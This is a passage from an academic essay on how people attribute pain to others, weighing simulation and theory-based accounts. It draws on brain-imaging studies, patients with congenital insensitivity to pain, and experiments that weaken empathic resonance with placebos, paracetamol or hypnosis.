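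The third set matters more for attribution. Its 71 participants judged whether each picture showed a painful scene, sometimes imagining it happening to themselves and sometimes to a stranger. The signature's scores for painful and harmless pictures didn't differ reliably under either instruction, so the participants were judging pain without any detectable trace of the pattern that accompanies feeling it. The test may have missed a real difference, however, and classifying a picture as painful is a simple form of attribution.

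### Pain that people believe is real

Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Neural dynamics between anterior insular cortex and right supramarginal gyrus*, tried to answer the salience objection by keeping the expression of pain the same and changing what observers believed about it. They filmed actors grimacing as a syringe touched their cheeks. In the "genuine" clips, the needle seemed to pierce the skin but actually slid back into the syringe. In the "pretended" clips, a protective cap covered the needle. Before each block of clips, the 43 participants read a label identifying the pain as genuine or pretended. After each clip, they rated how much pain the actor had expressed, how much the actor had felt and how unpleasant it was to watch.

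The shared regions responded to pretended pain, but parts of the anterior insula and the midcingulate cortex responded more to pain that participants believed was real. If the regions responded only to salient expressions, they should have responded equally to both. The extra activity in the insula also correlated with how unpleasant participants found the clips. The researchers concluded that this activity reflects a shared feeling as well as a reaction to a striking sight.

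This is a good reply to the claim that only the look of the face matters, but the clips weren't perfectly matched. Participants rated the genuine expressions as slightly more painful, and a bare needle entering a cheek looks more alarming than a capped one. The experiment also doesn't address the broader objection that the insula responds to how much something matters or how unpleasant it is, whether or not it involves pain. Believing that someone is really being hurt would increase both. Finally, the researchers had told participants to recreate the actors' feelings as vividly as they could, so the result may not apply to people who are simply watching.

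Singer still describes empathy as sharing an emotion by activating the networks that process it in oneself. The evidence for pain supports the weaker claim that many observers share some unpleasantness and a minority share something closer to pain itself. Even the unpleasantness may count as simulation under the combined definition, since it resembles one component of pain and could come from reusing the mechanism that produces that component. But an observer could not tell from that feeling alone whether the other person was in pain, disgusted or the victim of an injustice.

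### Whether the shared activity leads to the judgment

Even a perfect simulation of pain might not influence the observer's judgment. Saxe therefore distinguishes two kinds of mechanism. Co-opted mechanisms are mainly used for having an experience oneself, but they also run when one observes that experience in someone else. Attribution mechanisms produce the judgment that someone is in a certain mental state. Goldman's account requires both, and the judgment must be based on the co-opted mechanism's output. When Saxe reviewed the neuroscience in 2009, she found substantial evidence for each kind but none for a connection between them.

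Fear is one of her examples. People with damage to the amygdala show weaker bodily signs of fear and have trouble recognizing it in faces, which looks like the paired deficit simulationists predict. Yet they can recognize fear from someone's posture or situation. One patient, SM, also recognized it in faces once researchers told her to look at the eyes. SM didn't need a healthy amygdala to identify fear, and her difficulty apparently came from where she looked. The same could happen with pain, since someone who resonates less might also pay less attention to faces.

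Her evidence for attribution mechanisms comes mostly from studies of belief attribution. In one task, a neighbour watches through a window as someone puts a passport in a pizza box. While the neighbour is away, the person swaps the passport for a pair of scissors. Dana Samson and colleagues asked two patients with brain damage what the returning neighbour would think was in the box. WBA, who had damage to the left frontal lobe, tended to say scissors, because he had trouble setting aside what he knew. PF, who had damage to the left temporo-parietal junction, usually went by the look of the box and said pizza. Both could say what was really inside. So PF could still form beliefs of her own but had lost the ability to attribute them to others.

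People may not attribute pain the way they attribute beliefs. Saxe reports that the right temporo-parietal junction responds strongly to stories about what people think but only weakly to stories about hunger or tiredness, and pain is more like hunger than like a belief. Her review gives good reason to doubt that overlapping activity causes attributions, but it doesn't explain how people attribute pain.

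The best-known pain experiments also give reason to doubt the third premise. In Singer's study of couples, the volunteers learned that their partner was receiving a shock from a coloured signal, with no expression to mirror. Their insula could respond to the partner's pain only because they understood the signal, so attribution seems to have led to resonance rather than the other way round. The same is true of the extra insula activity in the experiment with genuine and pretended pain, because the participants had read the label before they saw the actor's face. Zhao and colleagues themselves favour a model in which people share a feeling because they have identified it.

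A simulationist could answer that resonance helps people judge *how much* pain someone is in, even when they already know that the person is in pain. In the genuine condition, participants who found the clips more unpleasant did judge the actors to be in more pain (a correlation of 0.69). But as with the correlation between physicians' distress and their estimates of patients' pain, the influence could run in either direction. The extra activity in the insula doesn't support this reply, because participants' ratings of how unpleasant they found the clips explained it, while their ratings of the actor's pain did not.

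### Recordings from inside the brain

Soyman and colleagues recorded neural activity directly from seven epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains while doctors prepared for surgery. The patients watched short films that showed either a woman's face as she received an electric shock or a belt hitting her hand, and they rated how intense her pain was. Activity rose with the rating at 27 of 85 recording sites in the insula, far more than chance would predict.

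This is the strongest evidence that activity in the insula is related to judgments of pain, but it doesn't show that the patients reached those judgments by simulating. The recordings covered only observed pain, so they can't show whether the same sites respond when the patients are hurt themselves. Some sites tracked intensity only in the films of the face and others only in the films of the hand, which would be surprising if both films produced the same pain-like state. The timing of the activity was also closely related to the movement of the hand in one case and the shape of the face in the other. The insula might therefore be representing the visible evidence of pain, or a judgment the patient had already formed. To find out whether the judgment depends on resonance, researchers have to alter the resonance and see whether the judgment changes.

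The order in which regions respond may also help. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Intracranial EEG signals disentangle multi-areal neural dynamics of vicarious pain perception*, recorded from 22 patients as they looked at pictures of hands that were or weren't being hurt. After each picture, the patients said whether the person was in pain. These are the times after a picture appeared at which each region's activity first differed between painful and harmless pictures:

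| Region | First difference |
|---|---|
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 60 milliseconds |
| Anterior insula | 120 milliseconds |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 180 milliseconds |
| Amygdala | 370 milliseconds |

Earlier research links the inferior frontal gyrus to observing actions and recognizing when they are painful. If it does this before the insula responds, the insula isn't the brain's first source of information that someone is hurt. However, a difference in activity after 60 milliseconds doesn't amount to a judgment that someone is hurt, and it may reflect how the pictures look. The researchers also had electrodes in the anterior cingulate of only seven patients, so the order in which these regions respond is provisional.

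### Two networks, but not two theories

If the shared regions don't fully account for how people attribute pain, other regions must contribute. Bruneau, Pluta and Saxe (2012), in *Distinct roles of the 'Shared Pain' and 'Theory of Mind' networks*, compared physical pain with emotional suffering by having 41 people read short stories in a scanner. In one story Joe breaks his ankle playing football, and in another John's girlfriend turns down his marriage proposal. Each story also had a version without the misfortune, in which Joe wins the ball or John's girlfriend accepts.

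Physical pain activated the insula and parts of the cingulate cortex. Emotional suffering activated the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the network people use to reason about minds. The two patterns of activity overlapped only in small parts of the cingulate. A direct whole-brain comparison was too weak to confirm the separation, but an analysis of regions chosen in advance supported it. In that analysis, the left insula responded to physical pain but not to emotional suffering, while part of the medial prefrontal cortex did the reverse. The midcingulate cortex and the thalamus responded to both.

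The participants who rated the characters' pain or suffering gave the emotional stories slightly higher ratings than the physical ones, averaging 3.53 and 3.26 out of 4. So they attributed a great deal of suffering without the insula response that goes with physical pain. The other participants were asked to imagine how the characters felt, and their right insula responded more strongly to physical pain than the raters' did. If the insula contributed mainly to the judgment, one would expect the raters to show the stronger response.

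We can't simply identify the first network with simulation and the second with theorizing. People reading about Joe can't see him wince, so they have to know what torn ligaments are and that they hurt before the insula can respond to his pain. Even activity in the "shared pain" network can therefore depend on stored knowledge. Activity in the second network doesn't have to be theorizing, either. Jane Heal thinks people simulate suffering by using their own reasoning from someone else's point of view, which could well involve regions associated with thinking about minds.

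The timing of brain activity provides separate evidence for two processes. Sessa, Meconi and Han (2014), in *Double dissociation of neural responses supporting perceptual and cognitive components*, used electrodes on the scalp, which measure timing far more precisely than fMRI. Twenty participants read a sentence describing a painful or neutral situation, then saw a face and had to say whether its expression was painful or neutral. A painful expression changed the brain's response between 110 and 360 milliseconds after the face appeared. A painful sentence changed it only between 400 and 840 milliseconds, although they had read the sentence before they saw the face. When both were painful, the two effects added up.

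This bears on de Vignemont's question of whether people appraise a situation before they mirror someone's pain or only afterwards. The early response to a painful face was much the same whatever the sentence described, as the late appraisal model predicts. The result may not extend to other contexts, because no sentence gave participants a reason to disregard the expression, for example by describing the person as a cheat or a fake. The early response could also reflect the salience of a grimace, although Sessa and colleagues traced part of it to the area around the left anterior insula.

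After seeing each combination of face and sentence, their participants rated how much empathy they felt for the person's pain. Compared with a neutral face and a neutral sentence, a painful face alone raised the average rating by about 0.3 points, and so did a painful sentence alone. Together they raised it by 2.6 points, much more than the 0.6 or so expected if the effects had simply added up. So people must combine what they see with what they know at some point before they report empathy, even though the face and the sentence had separate effects on the brain responses that the researchers measured.

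## How people who have never felt pain judge the pain of others

Ordinary observers have many memories of being hurt, so when they judge someone's pain correctly, a simulationist can always say they used those memories. People with congenital insensitivity to pain have few such memories or none. If they judge other people's pain well, they can't be doing it by remembering their own.

### A fault in the nerves

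Doctors first recognised congenital insensitivity to pain in the 1930s. Schon, Parker and Woods (2018), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, estimate that about one person in a million has it, and know of fewer than 30 cases in the United Kingdom. In all the known causes, the nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage to the body, either never develop or don't work. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006) traces some cases to mutations that disable a sodium channel in these cells. Touch and the sense of where one's limbs are usually remain normal. To test for the condition, doctors can press a pen onto a nail bed with a force of 5 to 10 kilograms, which most people can't bear.

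Babies with the condition injure their tongues and fingers while teething, and older children walk on broken limbs. They don't learn from pain how to protect themselves, so other people have to teach them (Medical Xpress, 2022).

The condition has two advantages over Huntington's disease for testing the rival accounts. The fault is in the nerves outside the brain, so it need not affect attention, memory or language, although some genetic forms also cause intellectual disability. The condition is also present from birth, whereas most patients with Huntington's disease felt disgust for decades before they fell ill.

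But some people with the condition have felt a little pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Headache* (2005) describes a 32-year-old shop assistant who had felt no pain when she burned herself badly on a radiator, had her teeth drilled without an anaesthetic and gave birth twice. The only pain she could remember was a headache that began three weeks after her younger brother died in a car accident. It felt like an enormous weight on top of her head, and she couldn't concentrate on her work. Her doctor had recorded it at the time, so she probably didn't invent it afterwards. Other patients have reported occasional headaches, or pain in an amputated limb.

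The case report favours the explanation that the headache arose in her brain, without any signal from her nociceptors. If so, her brain could produce pain but lacked the usual input. The condition may therefore leave people without the memories they would use to imagine an injury, but with the mechanism for simulating pain partly intact. A simulationist who believes in an innate mirror mechanism, as Barlassina does for disgust, could say that seeing someone grimace still activates it in these patients.

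*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the opposite worry, that a brain which has developed without pain may work differently from other brains. Because they grew up without pain, patients might have come to process other people's pain separately from their own sensations. Studying them would then reveal little about how everyone else judges pain in others.

### Descriptions, faces and accidents

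The main behavioural study is by Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?* They compared 12 patients with a large group of people who felt pain normally. Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) gives details of the tests. Pinpricks, strong pressure, pinching and temperatures of 0 and 50 °C didn't make any of the patients grimace or pull away. The participants then judged pain from three kinds of evidence:

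- **Descriptions.** They read about situations such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated the pain from 1 to 10, both for themselves and for someone else. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the comparison group's.
- **Faces.** They judged pain from facial expressions. The patients inferred it about as readily as the comparison group did.
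- **Filmed accidents.** They watched clips from a website of comic mishaps, such as a skateboarder landing on his back, a boxer badly straining an ankle and a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar. The clips didn't show the victims' faces or let viewers hear any cries. The patients gave lower ratings on the same 1 to 10 scale, and they differed more from one another. The clips also upset them less.

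The participants also completed a questionnaire on emotional empathy, which measures how strongly people say they share others' feelings. On average, the patients scored about the same as the comparison group. But among the patients, unlike in the comparison group, these scores were strongly related to pain judgments from both faces and accidents. Danziger (2013) explains in *Empathie et douleur* that patients with little empathy markedly underestimated the pain in the clips, while those with a lot of empathy estimated it correctly.

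Pure simulation cannot explain these results, because the patients could attribute pain. The results also fit poorly with a simulation-led hybrid modelled on Barlassina's account of disgust, since the patients did well with faces but had trouble with filmed injuries. A theory-led hybrid correctly predicts the results for faces and descriptions, but its defenders still have to explain why people who know that a drilled tooth hurts would underestimate the pain of a bad fall.

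The result for faces is slightly weaker than it looks. The test measured how readily participants inferred pain, and someone could do that readily without being good at distinguishing agony from mild discomfort in a face. With only 12 patients, the comparison would also miss a deficit of half a standard deviation more than half the time. Still, the patients' results were very similar to the comparison group's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't recognize a grimace of pain without having felt pain themselves.

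### Why the films were harder

The films contained more information than the one-line descriptions, so a lack of information doesn't explain the low ratings. A description may be easier to judge because it already identifies the kind of event. People often talk about having "a tooth drilled without a painkiller", for example, and a patient can remember what they say. Someone watching a gymnast fall has to judge how hard she landed, which part of her body she landed on and what that would do to her, and then estimate her pain from that. Most people can compare the fall with falls that hurt them.

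A patient who has often fallen off her bicycle has learned that falling doesn't hurt her. When she sees somebody else fall, she has to set that experience aside, and she may not do so completely. This would be an egocentric error, whether it came from simulating or from generalizing from her own case, and it would explain why her ratings are too low rather than just inaccurate.

The match on descriptions might also make the patients look better at judging pain than they are. The 2005 case report notes that people with the condition sometimes adopt other people's ways of talking about pain so as not to seem strange. A patient could learn this way that dentists' drills belong near the top of a pain scale and mosquito bites near the bottom. That knowledge is enough to attribute pain to someone in a dentist's chair, but it may not help her much with an accident that nobody has described to her.

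The patients may also have given low ratings because they looked at the injuries less closely. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that in a later brain-imaging study, the sight of someone in pain produced a much weaker response in visual areas towards the back of the brain in patients than in other people. People who have never had to watch out for pain may not examine an accident to see what it would do to them. If they did look less closely and this lowered their ratings, asking them to pay attention to how a victim lands should raise those ratings, as telling SM to look at the eyes helped her recognize fear.

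### What counts as underestimating

The patients rated the victims' pain lower than people who feel pain did, but this shows an underestimate only if the other ratings were about right. The clips came from a comedy website, so there was presumably no record of how much pain the victims felt.

Observers who can feel pain also tend to rate other people's pain too low when their ratings are compared with the sufferers' own. Danziger cites a study in which emergency patients rated their pain at 7.7 out of 10 on average, while the nurses rated it at 4.2. In another, of 738 patients who saw a general practitioner about pain, the doctor's estimate was more than 20 points below the patient's on a 100-point scale in 37% of cases. In an experiment with written cases of back pain and sciatica, doctors discounted severe pain more when the scan showed no slipped disc, even though they had seen the patient's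 rating.

These doctors and nurses had presumably all been hurt at some time, so having felt pain doesn't make someone good at estimating it in others. Danziger even suggests that everyone is more or less insensitive to other people's pain when there is no expression or visible injury. The comparison is limited because nurses may have other reasons for giving low ratings, such as having recently seen patients in worse pain. But it suggests that the patients' difficulty is partly an extreme form of a common one.

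Patients with high empathy scores didn't have this difficulty. They gave ratings in line with the comparison group's, although no fall had ever hurt them. So having felt pain isn't necessary even for estimating how much an injury hurts, but it seems to make this easier.

### How much the empathy scores can show

The link with empathy is the study's most interesting result, but it is based on only 12 people, so any estimate of its strength is imprecise. For a hypothetical correlation of 0.7 between empathy and pain ratings, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9, or from weak to very strong.

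The contrast with the comparison group is also weaker evidence than it seems. Empathy can correlate with people's ratings only if the ratings differ, and the patients' ratings of the filmed accidents differed more than the comparison group's. If nearly everyone who feels pain gives the boxer's ankle about the same score, there is little variation for empathy to explain. Empathy might affect both groups in the same way but produce a correlation only in the patients, who have no shared experience of injury to keep their ratings close together.

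It is also unclear why empathy would help. Patients who share other people's feelings may base their estimates on the distress they feel, or they may care more and so try harder to work out what an injury is like. Danziger favours something closer to the second explanation, since he describes empathy as driving these patients' emotional inferences. More caring patients may also have paid closer attention throughout their lives when other people talked about pain, and learned more as a result.

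### Patients in the scanner

In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned 13 patients and 13 healthy people. The condition is rare and Danziger led both studies, so many of the patients may have taken part in both, and the two studies are probably not independent. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La capacité d’empathie active des circuits spécifiques* describes photographs of a finger caught in a door and of a finger struck by a hammer. Other photographs showed faces in pain. According to ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), the researchers told participants to imagine how the person in the picture felt.

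The anterior insula and midcingulate cortex responded normally in the patients, although the researchers had expected a weaker response because the patients had never felt pain themselves. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that the team saw this as a challenge to the view that such activity comes from observers' own pain circuits mirroring the pain they see. The team suggested that it reflects how unpleasant or upsetting the sight is, which fits the other evidence that these regions respond to much besides pain.

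In the healthy participants, greater activity in the insula and midcingulate cortex went with greater physical arousal, but in the patients it didn't. So although the same regions were active in both groups, the patients may have been responding in a less bodily way.

When patients looked at injured body parts, those with higher empathy scores also had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low behind the forehead. When they looked at faces, those with higher scores had more activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, further back. The healthy participants showed neither relationship. Danziger's team linked these midline regions to taking someone else's emotional perspective and suggested that patients use them to make up for the lack of automatic resonance.

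This is plausible, but as with the medical practitioners, activity in such regions doesn't show whether someone is theorizing or simulating. Newton (2013), in *Walking a fine line*, describes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as the place where reasoning about minds and shared feeling combine. People with damage there have trouble imagining and understanding another person's feelings (cognitive empathy), but can still pass tests of reasoning about what others think. The instructions may also have produced some of the activity, since everyone in the scanner was trying to imagine what someone felt, which they don't necessarily do when they see an accident in the street.

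### Pain in a limb one has never had

People who can feel pain also attribute to others pains that they have never had and never could have. In Psychology of Pain (2009), the pain researcher Marco Loggia commented on the 2009 study by asking how people empathize with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man can understand menstrual pain.

In a 2011 study, Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues scanned the brains of a woman born without arms or legs and 13 women with typical bodies, according to the Kurzweil Library's *The rational aspect of empathy*. All the women watched videos of hands, feet and mouths performing tasks, such as grasping an object or eating, and videos of someone getting an injection. The researchers concluded that empathy draws on regions involved in reasoning as well as sensory and motor regions. It draws on the sensory and motor regions, for example, when someone with a missing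 limb empathizes with another person like her.

This woman and a patient who can't feel pain face different problems in judging the pain of a needle going into someone's hand. As far as anyone has reported, she can feel pain in the body parts she has. She can therefore remember how unpleasant an injection is, but she has no hand in which to imagine the prick. In de Vignemont and Jacob's terms, she could enact the affective component of the pain but not the sensory component in the right place.

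Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, cites a review which found that when people born without a limb see an injury to a body part they lack, only regions linked to emotional empathy respond, such as the anterior insula. The review concludes that they understand the pain by inference rather than by resonance. Gerrans reconciles this conclusion with the activity in the anterior insula, which is the usual evidence for resonance, by proposing that the inference comes first. Someone who works out that a needle hurts can then become distressed without any matching sensation. Singer's experiment with couples also suggests this order.

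The evidence from people with missing limbs is about brain responses, and Aziz-Zadeh's study includes only one such person. This evidence gives some support to the idea that people can attribute pain to others without a matching bodily sensation, but it doesn't show how accurately they judge that pain.

### Three explanations of the patients' judgments

Theory-theorists can say that the patients infer pain, and that attributing pain requires nothing more. The patients' parents and doctors have taught them which injuries are dangerous, and they have spent their lives seeing other people wince, cry and limp. A girl who can't feel pain can still notice that her brother screams when he touches the stove and stays away from it afterwards. According to the child-scientist view, other children build their theory of mind in the same way, except that they can also use their own injuries as data.

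This long training is consistent with theory-theory, according to which people infer pain using knowledge they have learned or inherited. But it limits what we can conclude about everyone else from these patients. They may have learned to recognize pain as people learn a foreign language, using rules that native speakers never think about. Even if the patients rely entirely on inference, a person with a working pain system might judge the same grimace by mirroring it.

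A simulationist can reply that the patients draw on other kinds of suffering, such as grief, humiliation or sickness. The shop assistant with the headache was ticklish and remembered intense itching from nettles. Schon and colleagues think people with the condition probably still cry from emotion, even if an injury doesn't make their eyes water. When such a patient sees someone's pained face, she may feel some of that person's distress and base her judgment on it. Danziger's team considered a similar explanation because other studies had found activity in the insula and midcingulate cortex during grief and social exclusion.

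This explanation fits the results well. A face conveys distress that a patient can share, whereas a film without faces or cries does not. It also explains why the more empathic patients gave higher ratings for faces. It fits the filmed accidents less well, because empathic patients also gave those higher ratings although the victims showed no distress. They would have had to work out that a fall was painful before it could distress them. A patient also can't tell from shared distress alone that the cause is pain rather than grief, or that a strained ankle hurts more than a stubbed toe. She needs knowledge for both, so at most this explanation supports a hybrid account in which simulation contributes some of the unpleasantness.

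Danziger, Prkachin and Willer conclude that people can perceive others' pain without having felt it, but may greatly underestimate it when there are no emotional cues, unless they are empathic enough to compensate. On this view, inference is enough if the evidence is good. But the patients judged the descriptions normally, even though these gave them very little evidence and no emotional cues. Cues that the patients have already learned to connect with pain seem to help, whether a grimace or the name of an injury. They do worse when they have to estimate the pain of an unfamiliar event from its physical details.

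A version of this last explanation seems to fit the evidence slightly better than the others. To test it, researchers could show patients the same accident without any reaction, with the victim's face visible, and with a caption naming the injury. If patients rely on learned cues, the face and the caption should both raise their ratings closer to other people's. If they depend on catching the victim's distress, the face should help much more than the caption.

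All three explanations allow people who have never felt pain to attribute it to others, and the studies are fairly convincing evidence that they can. The studies are less informative about emotional resonance, because these patients don't lack it. Their average empathy score was normal, and they can be upset by other people's distress even if they have never felt pain. Those with low empathy scores come closest to lacking both pain experience and emotional resonance, and they markedly underestimated the pain in the films. But a patient who rates a boxer's pain too low still judges that he is in pain, unless the rating is at the very bottom of the scale.

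## What happens to pain judgments when resonance is weakened or damaged

Since people with congenital insensitivity to pain don't lack resonance, a better test is to study people whose resonance is weaker than usual. Researchers can weaken it for an hour or two, for instance with a painkiller or hypnosis, and brain damage or long habit may weaken it for years. If people rely on resonance to attribute pain, weakening it should change their judgments as well as their feelings.

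Researchers can also use an intervention to test whether distress influences pain ratings or the ratings influence distress, which they can't tell from a correlation alone. If a drug dulls people's distress and their pain ratings then fall, distress probably influences the ratings, provided the drug hasn't also affected something else, such as attention.

The observers' task also matters. They may have to say whether someone is in pain, rate how much it hurts, or report how unpleasant it is to watch. Observers who give even a low rating are still attributing some pain, so a change in ratings can show that resonance affects people's estimates, but not that it is necessary for attribution.

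Detection itself depends on how well an observer can tell painful scenes from harmless ones and on how much evidence she wants before she says "pain". Psychologists separate the two by calculating an index of sensitivity, d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

An observer's d′ measures how well they tell painful scenes from harmless ones. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of painful scenes they call painful, F is the share of harmless scenes they call painful, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. An observer with an H of 90% and an F of 10% has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. A second observer, with an H of 69% and an F of 2%, has a d′ of 0.50 + 2.05 = 2.55. The second observer misses about three times as much pain but discriminates almost equally well, and is just more cautious about calling a scene painful. If weaker resonance only made people more cautious,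 they would still be able to tell painful scenes from harmless ones.

### Numbing the observer's own pain

Several experiments have reduced observers' own pain to find out whether they then respond less to other people's. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues used placebo analgesia, the relief people get from an inactive treatment that they expect to work. They gave participants a pill and compared them with people who had received nothing. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, used a placebo gel on one hand. They also summarize the results for the pill and for real painkillers, which an independent group tested using paracetamol. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* describes an experiment with hypnosis. These were the effects:

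| Treatment | Detecting pain | Rating the other person's pain | The observer's own distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo pill | Not tested | Lower | Lower |
| Placebo gel on the right hand | No sign of a problem | No lower for right hands than for left | No lower for right hands than for left, but possibly lower overall |
| Paracetamol | Not tested | Lower | Lower |
| Hypnosis | Not tested | Not tested | Lower, according to several participants |

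The pill provides the best evidence that resonance affects ratings. Participants received electric shocks, and signals indicated when another person was receiving one. When the other person was shocked, participants who had taken the pill had less activity in the midcingulate cortex and the left anterior insula. Naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid system, removed the pill's effects on both participants' own pain and their responses to the other person's pain.

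However, the lower ratings may have a different explanation. Participants could have rated another person's shock by recalling how much the same kind of shock had hurt them. If the pill had made their own shocks milder, they would give lower ratings even if they felt nothing on the other person's behalf, and naltrexone would raise the ratings again by restoring their own pain. Failing to allow for the fact that only they had taken a "painkiller" would be an egocentric error, but such an error needn't come from simulation.

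The gel experiment largely avoids this problem, because participants judged everyday accidents that they hadn't just experienced. A medical student posing as a doctor put a gel described as a "powerful local anesthetic" on each participant's right hand and a control gel on the left. Neither contained an active drug. The experimenters then secretly weakened the shocks to the right hand, so that the gel seemed to work. The effect lasted into a later task, in which participants rated their own pain at 3.64 on a scale from 0 to 8 for shocks to the right hand and 5.26 for shocks to the left. The researchers excluded 20 of their 78 recruits because the placebo had not worked on them.

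The final 45 participants looked at photographs of accidents to left and right hands. If they judged pain by consulting their own matching hand, the gel should have lowered their pain ratings for right hands. Hartmann and colleagues had registered this prediction in advance, and it failed. Participants rated the pain in painful pictures 5.42 points higher than in harmless ones for right hands and 5.38 points higher for left hands. When they rated their own unpleasant feelings, the differences were 3.80 and 3.67 points. The pain ratings were about 8 times as likely if the gel had no hand-specific effect as if it had the predicted one, and the unpleasantness ratings were about 14 times as likely.

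So people apparently don't rely on the matching part of their own body when they judge an injury from a picture. The muscle-specific response in Avenanti's needle experiment may be real but contribute nothing to the judgment. Participants could have relied instead on shared unpleasantness, which has no location, so a numb right hand need not affect it.

An unplanned comparison is relevant to that possibility. Before the experiment, 38 other people had rated the same pictures online without a placebo. They rated their own unpleasantness while viewing the painful pictures at 5.05 on average, against 4.08 for the people given the gel, but the two groups didn't differ detectably in how much pain they attributed. One would expect this if distress is a by-product of attribution. But the online group was older on average, wasn't lying in a scanner and had rated more pictures on more scales, so the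 gel may not explain the difference in unpleasantness.

In an earlier task with signals and shocks, the participants with the gel did seem to rate another person's pain lower, whichever hand received the shock. Their ratings thus fell when they could compare the other person's pain with their own shocks, but not when they judged pictures of accidents. This comparison doesn't fully explain the lower ratings, though, because their own left hands still hurt. If they had generalized hand by hand, they would have lowered their ratings only for right hands.

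The paracetamol result is useful because a different group obtained it with a real drug. But the same group also found an effect on empathy for other people's positive emotions. Paracetamol may therefore dull emotional reactions in general, which may lower ratings of all kinds. The placebo seems to be more selective. Hartmann and colleagues mention an experiment from their own laboratory in which placebo analgesia changed responses to unpleasant touch, both felt and observed, but not to pleasant touch.

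Hypnosis came closest to weakening resonance without changing anything else. An anaesthetist told participants, all fairly easy to hypnotize, that their right hand was going numb, and the temperature at which they reported pain rose by an average of 1.3 °C. In the scanner, 17 people looked at photographs of hands in surgical scenes and pressed a button whenever they saw a left hand. Without hypnosis, painful scenes activated the anterior insula, the amygdala and several other regions more than harmless scenes did, but under hypnosis this difference disappeared. The participants were as fast and accurate as before, and their brains still responded strongly to occasional pictures of other body parts, so they hadn't simply become drowsy.

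Several participants said afterwards that the painful pictures had upset them less. Nobody asked them how much pain the pictures showed, partly because giving ratings might have disturbed the hypnosis. The experiment shows that suggestion can weaken the brain's response to other people's pain, but it doesn't test attribution. It is worth repeating with a few ratings at the end of each block, and with faces as well as hands, since a simulation-led hybrid account predicts the largest effect for faces.

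### Doctors and offenders with psychopathy

De Vignemont's example of medical practitioners, from a 2007 study by Cheng and colleagues, suggests that people used to needles can detect pain despite a weak brain response to it. It is harder to say whether a weak response affects estimates of intensity. The nurses whom Danziger mentions gave much lower ratings than their patients did, but a nurse or doctor who has watched hundreds of injections also knows how little most people react to them. A theory-theorist would expect that knowledge to lower the ratings even without a loss of feeling.

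Newton argues that doctors learn to blunt their emotional responses so they can treat patients objectively. He also thinks that to interpret a patient's expression of pain correctly, a doctor has to reflect on her own vicarious response to it, a step close to Goldman's introspective stage. If both claims were true, doctors should get worse at reading expressions as they become more detached, unless they start using some other method.

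Comparing doctors with other people can't show whether training changes their feelings or pain judgments, because the groups differ in other ways too. Newton reports that students with less empathy tend to choose specialties with little patient contact, so a detached surgeon may have been detached before training. Researchers would have to test both in the same students before and after training.

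Researchers have also studied people with psychopathy, who are known for their lack of empathy. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues found that offenders with psychopathy had weak vicarious brain responses when they simply watched other people's experiences. When told to empathize, they responded much more like other people. Apparently, they could resonate but seldom did so spontaneously.

In Goldman's terms, the offenders' low-level simulation was weak, while their high-level simulation was largely intact. The result concerns brain responses, so it does not show how well the offenders detected or rated pain. Even if they judged pain perfectly, a simulationist could say that the task had prompted them to imagine it. A useful test would measure their spontaneous responses and their judgments of the same scenes, then check whether the instruction to empathize improved the judgments. If the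 instruction raised their vicarious responses to normal but did not change their judgments, it would be hard to maintain that the judgments depended on those responses.

### Spinal cord injury

A spinal cord injury can remove feeling from much of the body and often causes chronic pain. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025) tested 15 people with complete chest-level injuries and chronic pain, and 15 healthy people. The participants saw pictures of a hand touched by either a syringe needle or a cotton bud and had to say as quickly as possible whether each picture was painful.

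Accuracy averaged 96%, so detection was intact with pictures this clear, although a harder test might have revealed a difference. The injured participants were slower with painful pictures, averaging 942 milliseconds against 790 for the healthy group. They weren't slower in general, since with harmless pictures they averaged 868 milliseconds and the healthy group 898.

Galli and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects a weaker empathic reaction. That would fit the view that resonance helps people attribute pain but isn't necessary for it. But the experiment didn't measure resonance during the task, and attention could also explain the delay. People in chronic pain may be more alert to threats, and a needle may hold the attention of someone who has spent months in hospital. The pictures also showed hands, and the injured participants still had normal feeling in their own hands.

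The questionnaires don't clearly show a loss of resonance either. The injured participants scored lower on concern for others and on perspective-taking, but the groups didn't differ reliably in how much distress they reported feeling at others' misfortunes. Participants who scored lower on perspective-taking also tended to be slower to classify painful pictures (a correlation of −0.63). This hints that something more deliberate than resonance may speed up the judgment, but the sample was only 15 people. The participants did not rate how much pain the pictures showed.

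Chronic pain and loss of feeling are hard to separate in this group. The more unpleasant the injured participants had found their pain over the previous eight months, the less concern for others they reported. Galli and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Guadagni and colleagues, in which people with spinal injuries scored higher than others on perspective-taking. The patients in the earlier study had different injuries, mostly incomplete and in the neck, and the researchers hadn't taken chronic pain into account. Another research team found that people with paraplegia frowned less at the sight of painful stimuli, as measured by activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together. Resonance may well be weaker after a spinal injury, but the frowning and detection experiments involved different people.

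### Damage to the anterior insula

None of the evidence so far shows that people with weak resonance fail to notice pain. The best evidence that they might comes from a 2012 experiment by Xiaosi Gu and colleagues. They tested three patients with anterior insula damage after brain tumour removal, nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 14 healthy people (Mount Sinai, *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy*).

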